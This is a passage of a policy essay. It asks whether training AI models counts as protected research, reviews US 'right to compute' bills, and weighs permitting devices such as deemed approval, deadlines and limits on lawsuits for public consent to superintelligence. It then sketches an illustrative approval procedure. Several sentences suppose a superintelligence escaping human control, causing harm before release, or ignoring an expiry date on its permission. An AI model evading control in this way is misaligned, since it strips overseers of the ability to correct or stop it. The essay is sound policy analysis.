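Training a large model is harder to classify. It is plainly conduct, since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but so were Harvard's experiments. Germany's Constitutional Court has described scientific work as a serious, planned attempt to find the truth. Some training runs fit that description, as when engineers predict how a larger model will behave, train it to test the prediction, and learn something nobody knew. Others are closer to manufacturing, because the company follows a method it has already tested, wants a product, and keeps what it learns secret.

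A sensible test of whether a training run counts as research would look at what the run is meant to find out and whether other researchers can examine the method and results. A university's run to study how models learn to deceive would pass easily. A company's run for its next commercial model would mostly fail, though the experiments leading up to it might pass. A profit motive shouldn't disqualify the company, since drug firms do real research.

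However, calling a training run research does not settle whether the government may restrict it. A clinical trial is research by any definition, and regulators may still forbid it. Cambridge restricted the work of Harvard's biologists even though nobody doubted that they were researchers. Where the law protects research, the government needs a better reason to interfere, but a serious danger to other people's lives is enough under all the legal systems described here.

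This creates a difficulty for the Statement, whose public condition matters only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe. If voters then refused to allow a training run, their reason would probably be something other than safety, such as mass unemployment or the power of the company that owned the system. These harms come mainly from using a system, so a European judge applying a proportionality test could ask why the voters didn't allow the training and restrict only the use.

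The signatories can reasonably reply that a superintelligence could do harm inside the company before anyone released it, that thieves could copy it, and that its owners might gain enormous power without ever selling it. A public vote on deployment might therefore come after the important decision had been made. A scientific consensus on safety would also leave some risk, and General Comment 25 makes the acceptability of risk a matter for public deliberation. These arguments justify a veto over a training run intended to produce superintelligence, but not over a small model that couldn't do any of this. A ban broad enough to cover small models would also stop much of the building that Dean Ball thinks safety research requires.

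Selling a finished system to the public has the weakest claim to protection as research. Governments already decide which drugs and aircraft companies may sell. A veto on sales would restrict business, which may be unwise, but it wouldn't infringe the freedom of research.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect computing itself, whatever people use it for, so that it wouldn't matter whether a training run counts as research. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass such a law, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025). Its main provision covers government actions, including permits and local ordinances, that restrict people's ability "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" and infringe their rights to property and free expression. These restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored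 to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

Legislators listed four compelling interests as examples. A government may require risk plans where AI controls critical infrastructure, act against fraud, protect people from deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content, and deal with nuisances caused by data centres. So a Montana town could act against a data centre whose noise kept neighbours awake. An outright ban on data centres, like the one in Urbana, Ohio, would be harder to defend, because a court could ask whether a noise limit would have been enough.

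An early version of Montana's bill required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators replaced this with a requirement to write a risk management policy, and under the final text a company can write the policy after it starts using the system. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which urges Michigan to copy the law, wrongly says the law includes the dropped shutdown requirement.

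The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, promoted a model version in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Similar bills have not done very well:

| Bill | What it would protect | Whom it would bind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
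| Arizona HB 2342 (2025) | An individual's use of computing power at home | Local governments | Became law |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 (2026) | Owning and using computational resources | Government entities | Passed the House; did not become law |
| Ohio HB 392 (2025–26) | Using, developing, deploying and possessing them | Cities and state agencies | A committee approved it in June 2026, but the House had not passed it by August |
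| Arizona HB 2592 (2026) | Freedom from most agency rules aimed at AI | State agencies | The governor vetoed it on 19 June 2026 |

New Hampshire's bill passed a House committee 15 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. It then went to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Arizona's vetoed bill would have let agencies regulate AI only where the legislature had told them to address a specific harm. The governor called it redundant and said it would create barriers to adopting AI responsibly, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*.

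The wording of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* matters more for superintelligence than Montana's because it expressly protects developing and deploying AI. Its exceptions resemble Montana's, with an added one for keeping critical infrastructure running. But the bill exempts the legislature, so Ohio's lawmakers could still ban superintelligence, while a city would have to meet the strict test to do so.

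Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws, say that people shouldn't need a "permission slip" to innovate. In *Right to Compute Explained*, they count it as an infringement when a startup must get a licence simply because its product uses advanced AI, and they warn against requiring government approval to train advanced models. Fraud and other harmful conduct would remain illegal. Their approach works well for harms that a court can punish afterwards, but Ball himself concedes that lawsuits can't remedy the largest disasters.

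Opponents are more worried about local democracy. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from LSSC, a group that tracks what it calls abusive preemption, objects that most of the bills would set a very high legal standard for any local restriction on AI. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* notes that the laws appeared just as large companies were racing to build data centres.

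Even Montana's law would probably allow the state to stop a training run that it could show was likely to kill people. The law's list of compelling interests is open-ended, and its preamble cites industry leaders' fear of a "high risk to public health and safety" from some uses of powerful computers. But the state couldn't easily prohibit a run until the public had approved it, because the government would have to prove that the prohibition was necessary, and the absence of consent isn't itself a danger.

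Montana's legislature can repeal the act by an ordinary majority, and the act doesn't override federal law, so a ban passed by Congress would apply there too. New Hampshire's legislators considered a more durable measure, a constitutional amendment called CACR 6, but the House rejected it. If it had passed both chambers, two thirds of the state's voters would have had to approve it.

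## Deadlines, defaults and other devices that keep consent from becoming a veto

Governments that want more homes and power lines have usually kept the requirement for permission but limited how long officials may take, what they may consider and who may sue over their decisions. A law on consent to superintelligence could borrow these devices. Most of them make decisions much faster but lead to a few more mistakes. That trade makes sense for an apartment block, because a city can order repairs or even demolition. A wrong approval of superintelligence might be permanent, so a device is useful there only if it doesn't rely on correcting mistakes later.

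### Deemed approval

Local governments in the United States have 60 days to approve most changes to an existing phone mast. Under a 2012 law, they "may not deny, and shall approve" a request that doesn't substantially change the mast's dimensions, according to *Build America* (2025), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission. If they don't act in time, the company can notify them that the request counts as granted.

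Missed deadlines usually have milder consequences. Rinehart (2025), in *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance*, notes that a company waiting for a decision on a phone mast can gain the right to sue. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024) describes a Texas law that lets builders use outside reviewers when a city is slow.

| Application | Deadline | If the authority misses it | Can the project go ahead unreviewed? |
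|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing US phone mast | 60 days | The request counts as granted | Yes |
| New US phone mast | 150 days | The company may sue | No |
| Federal environmental impact statement | 2 years | The agency explains the delay to Congress, and the developer may ask a court to set a new date | No |
| Building permit in Texas | Varies | The builder may use an outside reviewer | No |

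The evidence that these deadlines work comes mostly from the industry. The FCC cites a trade association's figure that the number of small antennas has grown 110% since 2018, when the commission set new deadlines and limited local fees. But phone companies were building their 5G networks in the same years and would have put up many of those antennas anyway.

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 makes deemed approval the default for many businesses, from hotels to estate agents, though a government may depart from it for an overriding reason of public interest. Germany applies deemed approval only where a particular law provides for it. Such differences between countries make the directive's overall effect hard to measure.

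Deemed approval is unsuitable for superintelligence. A city can make a company take down an antenna, but a system that has escaped human control might not be removable. The applications still undecided at the deadline are also unlikely to be typical, because difficult ones take longest to review. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applications are dangerous, and that an authority runs out of time on a fifth of the dangerous ones and a twentieth of the safe ones. Deemed approval then lets through 65 projects that nobody has finished checking. Twenty of them, or 31%, are dangerous, compared with 10% of all applications.

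Texas offers a better model because a missed deadline there moves the review to someone else. For superintelligence, the law would have to choose the second reviewer in advance, since a company choosing its own would look for a lenient one.

### Hasty answers and late clocks

An official can meet a deadline by denying an application without deciding it on the merits. Oregon did this in May 2019, when it denied a water permit for the Jordan Cove gas terminal shortly before a federal deadline. The state said it lacked information and invited the company to apply again.

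An official can also approve too quickly. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees in return for review deadlines, which Rinehart credits with saving lives and producing $7 billion to $11 billion in benefits. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had several times the usual odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The drug regulator disputed their data, and withdrawals are rare, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the finding is a reason to avoid any deadline that pressures safety reviewers to approve.

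Other authorities delay the start of the review period or keep restarting it. The Clean Water Act gives American states at most a year to rule on certain permits. For more than a decade, the owner of dams on the Klamath River withdrew and resubmitted its request each year, by agreement with Oregon and California, so that the year never ran out. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the states had given up their right to decide.

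The FCC had to rule in 2020 on when its 60 days begin, and a court upheld that part of the ruling in 2024. Congress tried to address the same problem in a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026 and sent it to President Trump, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. As introduced, the bill gave an agency 60 days to decide whether an application was complete and another 60 to choose the level of review, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). But Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) argues that local staff could still stall some renewable energy projects by deferring a decision.

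A law on superintelligence could safely use deemed approval for one small step, the check that an application is complete. If the authority doesn't list missing documents within a month, the application could count as complete and the review would start, but the application would still need approval.

### Approval by published standards

SB 35, a 2017 California law, takes away a city's discretion over certain apartment buildings. It applies in places that have fallen behind on their state housing targets, and the building must include affordable homes and meet several other conditions. Manji and Finnigan (2023), of the Terner Center for Housing Innovation at Berkeley, explain that officials may judge such a project only against objective zoning and design standards and can't require a state environmental review. Officials have 60 days to decide whether a building of up to 150 homes qualifies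 and 90 days for a larger one. A building that meets the standards gets its permit even if neighbours object.

The law seems to work. A study sponsored by Pew Charitable Trusts compared projects that used SB 35 with similar ones from 2014 to 2017. In Los Angeles, the median approval time was 2.7 months for 18 projects under the law, against about seven months for 11 earlier ones. Nine projects in San Francisco took a median of about four months, but only one earlier project was similar enough to compare. Missing data made the results for Oakland and Los Angeles County unclear. From 2018 to 2021, developers used or applied to use the law for 156 projects with more than 18,000 homes, according to the Terner Center figures in Planetizen (2023). Some of those homes would have been built without it.

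Cities have resisted SB 35. Berkeley refused to apply it to a building that a developer had first proposed in 2015. The site was a car park in an area protected because of an ancient Native American shellmound. A court directed the city to approve the building, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court of Appeal Upholds Validity of SB 35*, but nobody built it. In 2024 the city and an Indigenous land trust arranged to buy the site for $27 million, with the trust paying most of it.

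Objective standards also need interpreting. American phone companies disguise some masts as pine trees, and a change to a mast that spoils the disguise loses its right to fast approval. The FCC now proposes to ask whether "a reasonable person" would find the disguise no longer effective, but lawyers can still dispute that at length.

Publishing the criteria for superintelligence in advance would let a company know what it has to prove and prevent officials from inventing new objections after it has proved it. But automatic approval under those criteria would be dangerous if Dean Ball is right that nobody yet knows how to write the tests. A gap in the criteria could be fatal, a far worse result than the ugly building that a gap in a zoning code may produce. Meeting the criteria should therefore be a condition for holding a vote, not a substitute for one.

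### One lead agency, two years, 150 pages

When several American agencies have a say over a project, one of them leads the environmental review. Congress strengthened this arrangement in 2023. The lead agency sets a schedule, normally has two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, and must keep the main text to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*, agencies must report missed deadlines to Congress every year and explain why they missed them.

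The page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of statements on energy projects fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed, and that 35% still exceeded 300. Their page counts exclude appendices, which the limits don't cover, so some material may have moved there. C3 News Magazine reports that only 39% of recent statements met the two-year limit, though many of those reviews must have begun before the limit existed. According to CEQ (2025), the two years end when the agency publishes the final statement, and its decision on the project can come later.

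Reviewing a whole programme first may save more time. The agency studies the common issues once and then does a shorter review of each project. Zapatka and Landau found that full statements that followed a programme review took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The sample was small, and the 593 days exclude the time spent on the programme review.

A single decision-maker suits superintelligence. A project would no longer risk being blocked because ten offices each had a small chance of refusing it, and the public would have one body to blame. But extra reviewers do catch dangerous projects, so the lead authority should have to get independent advice from several teams, without giving each a veto. A page limit on the safety case might help too. Voters, or at least journalists, could read 150 pages while specialists checked the appendices.

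### Limits on lawsuits

Opponents of a large British project usually have six weeks to ask a court to review the government's decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, courts have upheld only 4 of 30 challenges to approvals of major projects since 2008, and the average challenge takes 1.4 years. If the 26 failed challenges took that long on average, they delayed projects by about 36 years in total. A government taskforce put the direct cost of court challenges to some road schemes at £60 million to £120 million, Burges Salmon (2026) reports.

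The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 cut the number of attempts to bring a meritless judicial review claim from three to one. A judge first used the new rule on 24 April 2026, to end a challenge to a solar farm in Kent, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026). The ministry expects the package of reforms to save up to six months in cases that go to appeal.

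In May 2026, the UK Government's *Getting Britain Building* proposed going further. The House of Commons could vote to designate an energy project as critical, then vote again on the final consent after the usual examination. Opponents could challenge that consent only on human rights grounds. For other major projects, a minister would publish a draft decision and allow a fixed period for legal objections. The minister could then correct mistakes before the final decision, and judges would later reject any complaint that nobody had raised during that period.

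The American permitting bill would give opponents 150 days to sue in most cases, down from six years. Cox, Castle & Nicholson explain that people challenging an environmental review would have to show direct harm and have already raised the same objection in detailed comments. If they won, the court could send the approval back for correction within 180 days, but the project could continue in the meantime. Supporters often cite the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building. *Green New Deal Lovers Beware*, an article in the conservative Western Journal, repeats the institute's finding that such lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average and that the government won 71% of them. But those figures cover only cases that reached an appeals court, which are likely to be the slowest.

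If a company may run a superintelligence while a court considers whether the approval was lawful, the ruling may come too late to matter. The British window for suing is much safer because it brings the objections forward. Such a deadline works for an irreversible decision as long as the judges rule before it takes effect.

### Overruling local refusals

In a 2010 referendum, Massachusetts voters kept Chapter 40B, the state's 1969 affordable housing law. Under the law, a developer applies to one local board for a permit that covers zoning and everything else. If the board says no, and less than 10% of the town's homes count as affordable, the developer can appeal to a state committee. If the board misses its deadline, the permit is deemed approved. Developers have used the law to build tens of thousands of homes, many in suburbs that had allowed few apartments.

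This is preemption, but the voters who kept the law effectively agreed to limit what they could do as residents of their own towns. The American permitting bill would similarly give a federal commission more authority to approve interstate power line routes when state permitting stalls, according to Contractor.

Preemption makes sense when a decision affects more people than the voters who can block it. By that reasoning, a national vote on superintelligence should override a town's objection, but not the objection of another country whose people would share the danger. No existing body could hold a world vote. A treaty between the few countries able to build such a system is about the best substitute, though it would still leave out most of the people at risk.

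### Compensation

Developers can also pay the people who would lose. Denmark's renewable energy law of 2008 made wind companies compensate neighbours for lost property value and offer local residents at least a fifth of the shares.

However, offering money can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed a Swiss community that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste, and 50.8% of respondents said they would accept the site. When the researchers added an offer of several thousand francs a year for each resident, support fell to 24.6%. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that people who had been willing to do their civic duty didn't want to take what now looked like a bribe.

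An AI company could reasonably offer compensation for lost jobs, for example by putting shares in a public fund before it trained the system. That would help with one of the harms the signatories list, but compensation can't address extinction because nobody would be left to receive it.

### Trials and expiring permissions

Stockholm's congestion charge won its referendum after a seven-month trial. Regulators run similar trials when they let companies test a product under relaxed rules. In 2018, Rinehart notes, Arizona began allowing financial startups to do this for up to two years. A trial is only possible when somebody can end it, so regulators could offer one for weaker AI systems but not for superintelligence.

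A rule can also expire unless somebody renews it. Idaho let its entire administrative code lapse in 2019 and brought back the parts it wanted, which simplified 95% of the state's regulations, according to Rinehart. This shifted the burden of justification from critics who wanted to remove a rule to officials who wanted to keep it.

An expiry date on permission to run a superintelligence would help before the system existed, because a company that had waited two years after winning a vote would have to ask again. Once the system was running, the date would be useless if the system could ignore it. The American permitting bill, by contrast, generally stops agencies from revoking a permit already in effect, except in cases such as fraud or an immediate threat to health or safety. Investors in a pipeline need that kind of certainty. For superintelligence, the authority should be able to withdraw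 permission at any point before the system is running, on much weaker evidence than that of an immediate threat.

### An illustrative procedure

The devices that pass the test can be combined into a procedure. The one described here is only an illustration for the United States, and no government has proposed it. Its numbers fill in details that the Statement leaves unspecified, and other numbers might be better.

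1. Superintelligence stays illegal by default. Congress names one commission as the only body that can accept an application to build it.
2. Before anyone applies, the commission publishes its safety criteria, including the highest chance of losing control of the system that it will accept.
3. After a company applies, the commission has 30 days to list missing documents. Then the application counts as complete.
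4. Eleven scientists with no stake in the company have twelve months to decide whether it meets the criteria. At least eight must agree that it does. If the panel doesn't report, a second one, chosen in advance, has six months.
5. Anyone who wants to challenge the panel's finding must sue within 60 days of it, and anyone who wants to challenge the conduct of a vote must sue within 60 days of that vote. One named appeals court hears every case. No permission takes effect until the time for suing has passed and the court has ruled on any challenge.
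6. Six months after a favourable finding, the country votes on whether this company may build this system. Approval takes 60% of the votes cast.
7. The country votes again every twelve months until two results in a row agree. Two approvals give permission, and two refusals close the application for four years.

Suppose a company applies in January 2030 and everyone uses the full time allowed.

**Approval.** The scientists find in January 2031 that the system meets the criteria. In July, 63% of voters say yes, and a year later 64% do. If nobody sues, the company may start building in September 2032, two years and eight months after it applied. If the scientists withdraw their finding before the system is running, the permission lapses.

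**Refusal.** The scientists approve, but only 57% of voters say yes in 2031 and 55% in 2032. The application then closes until July 2036. A majority voted for superintelligence both times and lost, which is the drawback of a 60% threshold. Under that rule, approval requires at least three supporters for every two opponents.

If the first panel misses its January 2031 deadline and the second misses its July deadline, there is no vote and superintelligence stays illegal. The company can ask the court to order a finding, but the missed deadlines don't allow it to start building.

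The repeat vote does more than slow things down. Suppose that support averages 58%, just short of the threshold, and that events typically move it about three points either way from one vote to the next. A single vote would then approve superintelligence about 25% of the time on the strength of a good month. To find the chance of two approvals in a row before two refusals in a row, let *p* be the chance of approval in each vote and *q* the chance of refusal:

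P = *p*²(1 + *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

With *p* at 0.25, this gives about 13%. The rule also helps a company that has the support. If support averages 63%, the company would win approval about 84% of the time with a single vote and about 95% of the time with the repeated votes, because one bad month no longer decides the outcome. These figures treat each vote as independent of the last. If opinion drifts slowly, a second vote after only a year makes less difference.

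### Who could still block it

| Who | How many it takes | How they would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists on the panel | 4 of 11 | Decline to agree that the system meets the criteria |
| Voters | Just over 40% of those voting | Vote no twice in a row |
| Appeals court judges | 2 of 3 | Rule that the finding or the vote was unlawful |
| Senators | Possibly one committee chair | Never hold hearings on the commission's members |

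The first two are deliberate, because they put the Statement's two conditions into practice.

The last is a realistic danger in American government, where it can happen by accident. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, went without a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because presidents and the Senate hadn't filled its seats. Congress could avoid this by drawing the panel by lot from a list of qualified scientists, or by letting members stay until somebody replaces them.

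The illustration has no minimum turnout rule. Such a rule would give opponents another way to block a proposal. Italian referendums to repeal a law count only if half the electorate votes, so opponents often urge people to stay at home. In June 2025, about 30% voted and all five proposals failed.

### The objection that streamlining empties consent

Some defenders of public participation think reforms like these keep the appearance of consent but remove its substance. The British law that limited lawsuits also ended the duty to consult affected people and local communities before applying to build a major project. Developers must still publicise their plans, including in a national newspaper, according to TLT's *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025*. Barristers at Garden Court Chambers argue that court review protects participation, since communities with little money already face thousands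 of pages of technical documents. In America, clean energy and fossil fuel advocates found common ground on the permitting bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster, according to *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026). Indigenous groups objected that the bill would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes, as More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)* records.

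The objection is strong where a hearing or a lawsuit is the only power people have. A British village can't vote down a power station, so it has very little power left once it loses its consultation. Under the illustrative procedure, voters can refuse outright, which no consultation allowed. But a campaign group would have 60 days to find lawyers and study a technical finding, while the company would have had years to prepare. Public money for the opponents' experts would make that fairer. Six months is also short for a subject this difficult, although the Cambridge board needed only four months to study recombinant DNA.

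### The objection that it is still a veto

Critics of the Statement can reply that the procedure in the illustration amounts to a refusal. A company has to satisfy eight scientists and win two national votes, and if it fails at any stage the ban continues. Its opponents don't need a majority, since 41% of the vote is enough to keep the ban in place. Meanwhile, a company in another country may be building the same system without seeking public consent.

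This objection is correct. A deadline can stop a refusal from dragging on for years, and published criteria can stop officials from changing their reasons, but a rule that forbids something by default is still a veto, whatever the procedure. Foreign competition, the most serious part of the objection, is a reason to have a treaty and to keep the procedure short until there is one.

The usual fix for a permit system that refuses too much is to change the default, so that silence or a tie counts as approval. SB 35 and Chapter 40B both go partway toward this, which is acceptable because the state can tolerate an occasional bad building. A critic who wants the same for superintelligence has to argue that people could recover from a wrong approval, or that one is very unlikely. The critic may be right, but experience with building permits can't support either claim, because both are about the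 technology.
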